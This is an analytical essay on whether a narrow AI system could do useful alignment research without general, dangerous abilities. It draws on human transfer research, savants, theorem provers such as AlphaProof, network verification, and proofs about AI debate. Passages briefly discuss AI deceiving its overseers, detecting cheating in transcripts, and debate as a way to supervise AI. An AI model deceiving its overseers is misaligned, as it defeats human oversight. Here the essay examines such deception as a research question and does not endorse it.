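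Under "achievable", he objected that a relatively narrow AI probably couldn't contribute to alignment research while being too narrow to be dangerous. His reasons were that people had called much easier problems AGI-complete and that many people think research requires general reasoning. He also complained that OpenAI had admitted the least capable useful system might already be dangerous but hadn't discussed this further.

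When a reader asked which easier problems he meant, Elverlin said he hadn't seen a rigorous treatment of AGI-completeness. He listed four suggestions: full self-driving, detecting objects by sight, robust self-replicating machines, and robots that collaborate with humans. Narrow systems were already detecting objects when he wrote this, so his first reason is weak, since people calling a problem AGI-complete is poor evidence that it is.

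He then compared two tasks. One was to make a contribution to alignment research comparable to *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the risks of AI smarter than humans. The other was to drive from New York to San Francisco with no human intervention beyond things like filling the tank. The reader had thought writing the book seemed the narrower task. Elverlin was willing to bet that there would be no period longer than three months in which AI could match the book but couldn't make the drive.

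He admitted he couldn't give a strong argument for this. He could imagine an exceptionally able, well-trained chimpanzee having a 0.1% chance of completing the drive, but he couldn't imagine any chimpanzee writing something like *Superintelligence*.

### Whether anyone can settle the bet

Elverlin loses only if AI can match the book more than three months before it can make the drive. By 2026, cars had come close to making that drive. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes how a customer, David Moss, rode more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina in his car without intervening. Richman's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (2026) reports that by September the car had reached 20,000 miles without an intervention.

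A January trip is closer to the route in the bet. Hurd (2026) reported in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* that Alex Roy and his team covered 3,081 miles in 58 hours and 22 minutes, partly through snow. The system disengaged once, when Roy touched the wheel by accident. When a team member was stranded at a rest stop, the others let the car make a 90-minute detour to collect him rather than take over. This was the team's first success after testing each new version of Tesla's software on the route, so it doesn't show how often the car would complete the trip.

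All these cars also had people on board who could take over. Tesla aims to let customers' cars drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, but only within its robotaxi service (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The service's zones cover parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

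Trucks have gone further without a driver, but on fixed routes. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, claims more than 500,000 driverless miles, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*. One of its routes runs between Dallas and Houston. Aurora also opened a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, initially with a safety driver on board, according to CDLLife's *Aurora says 1,000 mile driverless lane ‘extends well beyond current hours-of-service limitations’*.

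It is much harder to judge whether an AI has matched *Superintelligence*. OpenAI's estimate of what its agents can do alone covers research tasks of a few hours, and a book takes far longer. Bostrom's book mattered largely because it persuaded people to take a set of problems seriously, an effect nobody could have measured within three months of publication. An AI's book might also go unread despite being just as good, or become famous because an AI wrote it, even if it were worse.

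If the bet is about one trip without deliberate intervention, Elverlin has probably won. The January drive would count if the judges overlooked the different route and the accidental touch, and nobody has shown that an AI could match the book by October 2025. If the bet is about a car that can reliably make the trip without supervision, these drives don't settle it, and the two sides would need a judge they both trusted to assess the book.

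Winning the bet would do little to support his larger argument, however. Driving across the country isn't a catastrophic ability, so the bet doesn't test whether useful alignment work is harder than some dangerous task. Tesla's driving software also can't write a work of philosophy, so if it masters driving, a narrow system will have solved another problem on Elverlin's list.

### Generality as a threshold

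Critics also have an argument that doesn't require reductions. If general intelligence is all-or-nothing, and only systems that have it can make new discoveries, then no narrow system can be good at original alignment research. Defenders of this view set it out in 2023 to explain the pessimism of people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who may not accept it in this form.

Defenders of the threshold view draw their main analogy from Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while a lesser machine can never do some computations. They think something similar is true of minds. Humans can form a concept of almost anything and then use it in further thinking, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as one strategy. On this view, general intelligence is a way of planning that works with any new concept a mind can form, and a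 system that lacks it can only adapt methods it already has.

Defenders of the view that only a general intelligence could solve alignment argue that no mind could be original only in mathematics. Inventing a new field of mathematics requires mastering unfamiliar concepts, and a system that can do that also has the basic abilities needed to invent deception. They conclude that an automated alignment researcher will be either too limited to find anything new or general enough to threaten humanity.

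The defenders explain the abilities of language models by saying that the models have learned an enormous number of methods with blanks to fill in. For example, a model that is told "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name. It has already learned a method for handling variables and only has to fill in the new one. But the defenders admit that an outsider can hardly distinguish a large enough stock of such methods from general intelligence.

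One possible test of general intelligence is to train a model only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it makes later discoveries. If the gap is short, the model might succeed by combining known ideas. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, only a genius could pass, so most people would fail even though they are generally intelligent. Some gap in between would probably work, but it is unclear how to find it.

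Critics replied that the analogy could equally support the opposite conclusion. Some extremely simple machines are Turing-complete, so if intelligence has a similar threshold, AI may have crossed it decades ago without dramatic results. The defenders answered that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that a system also needs a planner that can use the concepts it builds. Critics pointed out that programmers had already combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms in many ways, without a comparable jump in the quality of results.

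Another reply was that gradual change can look like a threshold. Suppose each advance a system makes leads to another that is *r* times as large. If the first has size *a*, and *r* is below 1, the total is

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a*/(1 − *r*)

The total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when it is 0.8, and 10*a* when it is 0.9. At the threshold of 1, the total grows without limit, but a system at 0.9 still achieves five times as much as one at 0.5. If AI research works like this, systems below the threshold could do a great deal of useful work.

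Critics also asked why a system just past the threshold would be dangerous, since nearly all humans are past it and can't take over the world. The defenders said that humans are held back by limited brainpower and control over their own minds, and that there is no reason for AI to stop at the same level. They accepted that a weak general AI might exist for a while, but they expected developers to miss it because it would behave much like earlier systems. On this view, a useful system that isn't yet dangerous could still exist, but it would be general rather than narrow.

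The history of AI is some evidence against a sharp threshold. People once thought that logic, strategic games, language and art depended on some general core, but machines have become good at each without an obvious jump to general intelligence. Defenders of a threshold can reply that the jump hasn't come yet, and nobody can rule that out without a test that detects it.

### One name for many tasks

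Even if there is a threshold, some parts of alignment research may fall below it and others above. A program that checks a proof about a small AI system needs no understanding of people. One that reads transcripts for signs of cheating needs some, but doesn't have to invent a research programme. Deciding what a safety test fails to cover may require imagining how an AI would deceive its overseers, which is much closer to the abilities that worry the critics.

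People also disagree about which tasks count as alignment. Elverlin argued that when InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fails to follow a simple one, it lacks capability rather than alignment. A commenter argued that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capabilities, but training a model that already understands them to follow them is alignment. Leaving such everyday work out of the definition makes it easier to call the rest AGI-complete. If the definition includes everyday work, some alignment tasks, such as anticipating new kinds of deception, could be AGI-complete while others, such as checking proofs, are not.

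## What human specialists suggest about narrow AI researchers

Until recently people did all research, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence on whether a good researcher can be narrow. Many excellent researchers are unremarkable at politics, business or deception. This suggests that someone can be very good at research without being good at gaining power, which is encouraging for supporters of a narrow alignment researcher.

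But "unremarkable" here means unremarkable for a human. A physicist with no talent for politics can still keep a secret, flatter a superior, hire a lawyer and tell a passable lie, none of which AlphaGo can do. An AI with the physicist's mix of abilities would be an uneven general system rather than a narrow one.

### Three reasons why a specialist stays narrow

A mathematician who has never held power may lack the ability to get it, may never have had the time to learn how, or may not want it.

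These explanations have different consequences if someone can copy her, as people can copy an AI. If she lacks the ability, so does the copy, and practice won't help much. If she lacks only time, the copy's owner can give it more. If she lacks interest, the owner can try to change what the copy wants, and AI developers already use further training to change how their models behave. Only a lack of ability would keep a copy safe in the hands of someone who wanted to misuse it.

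Time limits people far more than it limits an AI. Suppose a field takes 20,000 hours to master, or about ten years of full-time work. A person could master four such fields in a forty-year career. A thousand copies of an AI, running day and night at human speed, get 24,000 hours of practice in a day, and developers can train one model on everything the copies did. The AI may well learn more slowly from each hour than a person would, but even if it needed a hundred times as much practice, it would master the field in about 83 days.

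In his 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo said that mathematics relies much more on pattern recognition than running a company does. A chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation, the ability to think about her own thinking, and enough coherence to pursue the same plans for years. A mathematician might lack some of these for any of the three reasons, so her failure at business wouldn't show which reason applied.

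### Whether training in one skill improves others

Psychologists have studied transfer, in which skill gained on one kind of task carries over to another, for more than a century. Near transfer is between closely related tasks, like geometry and calculus, and far transfer is between loosely related ones, like chess and mathematics. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes Thorndike and Woodworth's common-elements theory, which predicts that transfer depends on how many features two tasks share, so near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

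Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on children and young adolescents to measure how much learning chess, learning music or practising working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it) improved schoolwork and general mental skills. Some experiments compared the trained children with others who did nothing extra. Better ones gave the other children a different activity, to allow for the excitement of doing something new. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations. A benefit of 0.34 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

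| Training | All comparisons | Compared with children who did nothing extra | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefits of music and memory training for unrelated skills almost vanished in the better experiments, but near transfer persisted. Children who practised one memory task improved on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even when the comparison group did another activity.

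Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants, including adults and older people, and added video games and games that involve exercise. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only studies with an active comparison group and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found no real difference between the kinds of training. The evidence on chess is still limited, because the corrected analysis included only three chess samples. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* finds no better support for claims that general mental training helps athletes.

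Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of mental ability, which puts the average player above roughly 69% of non-players. Sala and Gobet attribute this gap to people with higher ability being more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Chess expertise comes mostly from specific knowledge, including tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces. *How Experts Differ from Novices* makes the same point about experts in general, whose knowledge affects what they notice and how they interpret it.

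This is good evidence that practising one skill doesn't automatically improve unrelated ones. It is much weaker evidence that a narrow AI researcher is possible, because every child in these experiments already had a general mind. A chess course adds a little to a child who can already talk, make plans and deceive people. An AI trained from scratch starts with none of these abilities, so its training has to produce whatever general ability research requires.

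The experiments also tested what people had picked up without being taught. Chess lessons may not improve a child's Latin, but she could still learn Latin if someone taught her. Most of the courses were also short, and years of study may have a different effect. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, judge that intelligence probably leads people to stay in education longer, and that education also appears to raise intelligence slightly.

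### Savant skills

People with savant syndrome are the closest human example of specialists who lack ability in other areas. They have a developmental condition such as autism and a remarkable talent, which *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* describes as far above their overall level of functioning. In rare cases, the talent exceeds anything seen in the general population. Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist, can draw extremely detailed cityscapes from memory.

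About half of all savants are autistic, and 10–30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*. The range is wide partly because researchers define talent differently, a problem that *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) also describes. The skills usually fall into five areas: music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and working out the day of the week for a given date. Savants often have an outstanding memory, but only for their own area.

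Calendar calculators' talent can go well beyond memory. According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language*, some work out the rules for themselves after seeing only a few calendars. They can name the weekday of 31 July 1914 and just as quickly list the years in which March begins on a Friday. The rules are compact, however, because a year can begin on any of seven days and either is or isn't a leap year, which gives only 14 possible calendars.

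Savants therefore show that a mind can master a system of rules while struggling with much else, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow AI to check proofs. But none of the five areas of savant skill involves deciding which experiment to run or what a safety test fails to cover, and savants' mathematics is typically fast mental arithmetic. Exceptional skill also doesn't seem to reduce social ability. Autistic people with special abilities tend to have better social skills, or fewer autistic traits, than other autistic people.

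### The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all of them, which we would not expect if mental abilities were fully separate. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that when 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 different tests, all 55 pairs of tests had a positive correlation. Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904. Psychologists summarise what a person's scores have in common with a single number, called the general factor or *g*.

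John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found a general factor in every one, including studies by researchers who had denied it existed. It accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, and sometimes more. *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) covers 97 samples with 52,340 people. A single factor emerged from the first analysis in 71 samples and from a second in 23 more. On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the differences. As The Psychologist pointed out, the factor need not be the same in every sample, though that is the obvious explanation.

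How much of the difference in people's test scores a general factor explains depends on the tests. Two groups of researchers used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The general factor explained 40% in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, but only 24% in *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank*, where some of the tests measured the general factor poorly. In *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, a general factor explains 46.8% of the genetic differences in scores on 12 tests, and the rest are specific to each test.

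A simple model shows what a figure of 40% means for specialists. Suppose two skills each owe 40% of their variation to the general factor and have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then

*r* = √0.4 × √0.4 = 0.4

Someone three standard deviations above average at the first skill (about one person in 740) will on average be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 standard deviations above average at the second. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one in ten of these people will be below average at the second skill. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with some researchers being hopeless at business, though they aren't typical.

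Nobody knows what causes the factor. Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, with no single general ability behind them. AI researchers don't have a better account. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo defined AGI partly by the general intelligence that humans have, but conceded that this was imprecise because people don't really understand general intelligence.

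The general factor also describes differences between people, so it gives critics of narrow AI little direct support. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, no test scores would correlate, but people would be just as general as they are now. So the correlation between two skills doesn't show how much of the brain's machinery they share, and the same caution applies to any general factor in AI models' benchmark scores.

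Standard tests measure skills such as memory, reasoning, speed and vocabulary, but not deception or the pursuit of power. Job performance is more relevant here. Deary and colleagues report moderate correlations between intelligence and performance at every level of job complexity, slightly higher for more complex jobs. They also warn that general intelligence is "far from being all that matters".

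### Scientists outside their own field

Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, tried to separate knowledge of a research area from general skill at experiments. They asked two groups of researchers and a group of undergraduates to design experiments and interpret the results. Only one of the two groups of researchers already worked in the problem's area, such as memory.

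The psychologists used many skills that weren't tied to one research area, according to *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, an earlier report of the work. Bright, motivated undergraduates lacked many of these skills, so intelligence and effort hadn't been enough to acquire them. Some of the general skills weren't unique to scientists. This supports the view that an AI able to design good alignment experiments could design good experiments on other subjects, although moving between branches of psychology is a much smaller step than moving from science to politics.

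The further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have, a pattern called the pivot penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data behind this finding but suggests other explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and the timing of rewards. It also says the study pays too little attention to the benefits of changing direction.

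A scientist who moves to a new field has to learn its literature, methods and unsolved problems, so the penalty for switching seems to come mostly from a lack of practice. The penalty is evidence that expertise is specific. But an AI that had already read the literature of both fields would avoid much of it, and such a penalty gives no reason to think the scientist couldn't eventually become good at the new work.

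### What evolution prepared the brain for

Ngo argued that evolution prepared human brains far more for competing with each other than for science. If he is right, humans are a poor guide to how hard science would be for a mind built to do it.

He also thought people seek power mainly because it resembles things their ancestors evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe, though he later agreed this wasn't the only reason. He suggested that evolved emotions and rewards drive human goals, and that without them people would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns.

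Ngo gave the example of an imaginary species that has only a chimpanzee's general intelligence but evolved in a place where survival depended on intellectual work. He claimed that this species would be better at science than humans. He applied the same reasoning to an AI that had learned only to answer questions and did so as well as a person. He argued that getting this AI to match people at practical tasks, without training it on them, would be more like teaching science to a chimpanzee than like teaching an adult human to reason about a new subject.

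Yudkowsky thought that science and power-seeking use some of the same mental machinery. People prove theorems by reusing ways of thinking that their ancestors developed for making handaxes and dealing with each other. Proving a theorem also involves pursuing goals, since a mathematician chooses smaller results to prove on the way to a larger one. Yudkowsky expected people who don't know about this shared machinery to overestimate how separate the skills are.

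Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Neither bias settles how far science and power-seeking rely on the same mechanisms.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted Ngo's comparison with chimpanzees. She found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. For instance, an AI that can predict how a committee will react to each of ten messages only needs to pick the one with the best result. Ngo answered that her point wasn't enough to defend Yudkowsky's more extreme view that all these tasks are fairly similar for a general mind.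 Barnes said she hadn't been trying to defend him.

Her doubt weakens Ngo's argument more for alignment research than for physics. A physicist can do excellent work without predicting what anyone will do, but an alignment researcher has to predict how AI systems will behave, and often how people will respond to them. The evolutionary argument gives a fairly good reason to expect an AI physicist to be safer than its scientific ability suggests, but much less reason to expect this of an AI alignment researcher.

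### From people to trained networks

Two lessons from human specialists probably carry over to AI: a researcher can be excellent at research and ordinary at other things, and training on one task shouldn't be expected to improve everything else. The common-elements theory also implies that closely related skills tend to develop together. That makes it harder to separate alignment research from capabilities research, since the two share much of their daily engineering.

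An AI that is poor at something now may not remain so. Ngo imagined an agent that was trained on experiments lasting hours or days and would lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model, had learned to use about 380 tokens (pieces of text) at a time and then coped with about 4,000. This tenfold increase is much closer to near transfer than to far transfer, but it shows that a network can do more than it was trained to do.

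Speed can also compensate for a weak skill. A human negotiator has to reply within seconds, and a bad one may be bad partly because she thinks of the right answer only after the conversation ends. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as she does gets 100 minutes of thought during a one-minute pause. It could also have dozens of copies of itself draft replies, then choose the best. An AI with her talent for negotiation could therefore negotiate much better than she does.

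Training data may be the largest difference between human specialists and AI systems. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that brains and current AI systems both have fairly general learning processes, and that AI systems differ from one another mainly in their training data. A shy mathematician may never have studied persuasion, but a language model trained on much of the internet has learned from sales manuals, court transcripts and spy novels, so her narrowness is a poor guide to how narrow the model is. Developers could train an AI from scratch on only mathematics and computer code, which would make it more like a savant, but it would know very little about the people whose intentions alignment researchers want AI to follow.

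## What narrow mathematical systems can contribute to alignment

An AI that proves theorems and does little else is probably the best candidate for a narrow alignment researcher, and in 2021 even Yudkowsky accepted that one might be safe. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He suggested that people could try to build a system that memorised a huge number of proof patterns by practising on its own, then searched through them without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he couldn't rule it out. He was also "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, before the world ends.

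Yudkowsky saw little overlap between such a proof and alignment research. But he told Ngo that if an AI could somehow save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to humans, building it would take priority over every other line of research. So it matters how much of alignment people can turn into theorems, and whether the systems that prove them are narrow.

### How a search-based prover works

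A prover writes in a formal language, where every statement and proof step is computer code. The systems described here use one called Lean. A proof in Lean starts with the theorem as a goal. The prover then applies commands called tactics, each of which proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one tactic could rewrite the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. The goal is then to show that 2*m* + 2*n* is twice some whole number. Another tactic supplies the number *m* + *n*, and a third does the algebra. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

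Lean checks every step of a proof and rejects bad arguments, so people have to trust only the checker, even if the prover is careless or dishonest. The one loophole is a placeholder command called "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it, so a finished proof must not contain it.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking it. If ten tactics look reasonable at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences, and nearly all of them fail to prove the theorem. A search-based prover uses a trained model to predict which tactics are promising and a search program to explore the best candidates.

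Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. It combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model first learns to imitate human-written Lean proofs by predicting the next tactic from the current goals. AlphaProof then searches a tree in which each branch is a tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search starts with the part that looks hardest, because the proof is incomplete until every part is proved.

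AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements. Gemini started with about a million problems, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that it produced 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which helped it with harder problems. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. When AlphaProof got stuck on a competition problem, it made up variations and trained on those until it could solve the original.

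At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean for them, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

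AlphaProof is about as narrow as a capable modern AI gets, because it produces only Lean code. Its training depended heavily on general AI, since Gemini wrote most of its practice problems, but the trained system can search for proofs without Gemini. This is an encouraging precedent for the narrow proposal because it shows that developers can use a general model to build a specialist and then run the specialist on its own.

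### What the specialist adds at research level

The DeepMind team moved from competitions to open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). They tried 353 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In their full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a rough Lean proof with gaps, then called AlphaProof to fill them. A cheaper Gemini model ranked the attempts so that later ones could build on the best. The system solved nine problems for a few hundred dollars each.

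The researchers then tested parts of the system separately on the same nine problems. AlphaProof alone solved none of them. A basic loop, in which Gemini wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again, solved all nine. Compared with this loop, the full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most of the rest. The narrow prover therefore saved some money, but solving the problems required the general model. Versions of the basic loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none, which suggests that Lean's feedback and repeated attempts can't make up for a weak model.

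Other cases follow the same pattern. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, produced a formal proof from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a harness turned seven theorems from two research papers into complete Lean proofs after Aristotle had failed on both papers. Aarhus University, where one of Tsoukalas's co-authors works, notes that the strongest mathematical systems are typically harnesses built on leading general models.

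Aristotle has also corrected a proof while formalizing it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that Aristotle was given a proof drafted by ChatGPT and produced a complete Lean proof. The researchers then noticed a gap in ChatGPT's argument and couldn't understand how the formal proof had succeeded. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked. People could rely on the theorem before they understood why it was true, which is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind when he asked for theorems that nobody needed to explain.

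### Searching for a high score

Another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, searches for objects or programs that score well rather than for proofs. The user supplies an evaluator, ordinary code that scores each candidate. A general language model rewrites some of the better candidates, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for good arrangements, rather than adjusting the lines one by one. It gives each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the program by the best arrangement found. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of arrangements.

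AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the 67 problems the team tried and improved on it in several. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* also reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On similar problems, AlphaEvolve got better results than an earlier, more specialised AI.

AlphaEvolve combines a narrow evaluator with a general language model that proposes changes. More search can partly make up for a weaker model. On one simple problem, a cheaper model, at about a thirtieth of the price per word of output, needed roughly twice as many calls to reach a good answer. Running it many times was also the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. The safest version of AlphaEvolve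 for alignment work would use the weakest model that can do the job, and these results suggest that a weak model can do it only for the easier problems.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually as candidates improve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics lack one, because they require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. Alignment researchers could, for example, use AlphaEvolve to improve a program that detects cheating in transcripts, scoring it by how many known cases it catches. The result would be useful only if the known cases resembled the ones that matter.

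### What kind of model wrote OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. If a dedicated prover had written them, they would be strong evidence that narrow systems can do original research across a whole field.

The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. Two of the exceptions are a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the Riemann zeta function, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An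 Unreleased Model*.

The zeta result is the closest yet to Yudkowsky's example. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript contains a claimed proof of a much weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. Independent mathematicians have not confirmed it. Reviews of major results usually take months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

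OpenAI has not named the model, but calls it an internal frontier model and says it will keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics and other sciences. That sounds like a general model given mathematical problems rather than a specialized system like AlphaProof, although the description doesn't reveal how much of its training was mathematical. A general model would also fit OpenAI's earlier practice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, the company said that a general-purpose model achieved its gold-medal olympiad score in 2025. If the new results hold up, they will show that AI can prove a great many new theorems, but they won't be evidence that a shallow, specialized system could do the same.

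### Proving a bound on a network

Some alignment questions already have formal versions. The most developed is whether a neural network's output can ever leave a given range. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, that computes how far apart they are:

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A quick way to find an upper bound on the output is to bound each ReLU separately. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is never more than 1, the first ReLU is at most 1. The second is also at most 1, so the output is at most 2.

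This bound is correct but too loose. To reach 2, the network would need *x*₁ to exceed *x*₂ by 1 and *x*₂ to exceed *x*₁ by 1 at the same time. Splitting the problem into cases removes the impossible combination:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

The output is therefore never more than 1, and it reaches 1 when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. An engineer who needs a guarantee that it stays below 1.5 can get one from the split but not from the quick method.

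Proving properties of a neural network is difficult because there are so many cases. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of about this size that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Their solver ruled out most combinations without examining them. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody can check them this way.

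A narrow prover could help by choosing which cases to split and which to handle with a quick bound. This job is close to ideal for a narrow AI because the checker would still have to accept the proof, so a bad choice would waste time but couldn't produce a false guarantee.

Researchers have also tried to prove how accurate a network is. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. That takes about 16.8 million runs for a network that reads four numbers from 1 to 64, and about 281 trillion for one that reads eight. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs, called compact proofs, for small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest number in a list. They used their understanding of each network's inner mechanism to skip most of the inputs. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee less accuracy, but a better understanding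 of the mechanism improved the guarantee. The length of a proof can therefore measure how well someone understands a network, which gives an AI prover a score to aim for. However, small errors in such arguments add up quickly, so it's unclear whether the method can work for large models.

### Proofs about debate

AI debate is a proposal for supervising work too complex for a person to judge directly. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides which one won. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about a particular set of debate rules.

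Suppose an AI called Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support an assumption she has made, and says that 66 of them do. If most don't, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If a second AI, Bob, checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported her, a single false claim could have overturned the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it.

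The rules therefore let Bob win immediately if Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims, Alice breaks that one down in turn, and after *d* rounds a person judges the single claim that is left. The fragility of an argument is a number, *ρ*, which is about 4 when Alice names 66 papers and 50 when she names 50. Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least

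1/*ρ*ᵈ

whatever strategy she uses. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times would catch a false answer with 99% probability and take 293 human judgements at most, whereas checking every small claim would take 99³, or 970,299. They also prove that no other rules can do much better if all they can do with human judgement is ask for it.

Under the restriction on fragile arguments, Alice loses even when she honestly and correctly says that exactly 50 papers support her. Many arguments for safety also require every smaller claim to be true, and for those the theorem offers no improvement over checking everything. For example, if a system is safe only when all of its 100 components work, one false claim overturns the conclusion, so *ρ* is 100.

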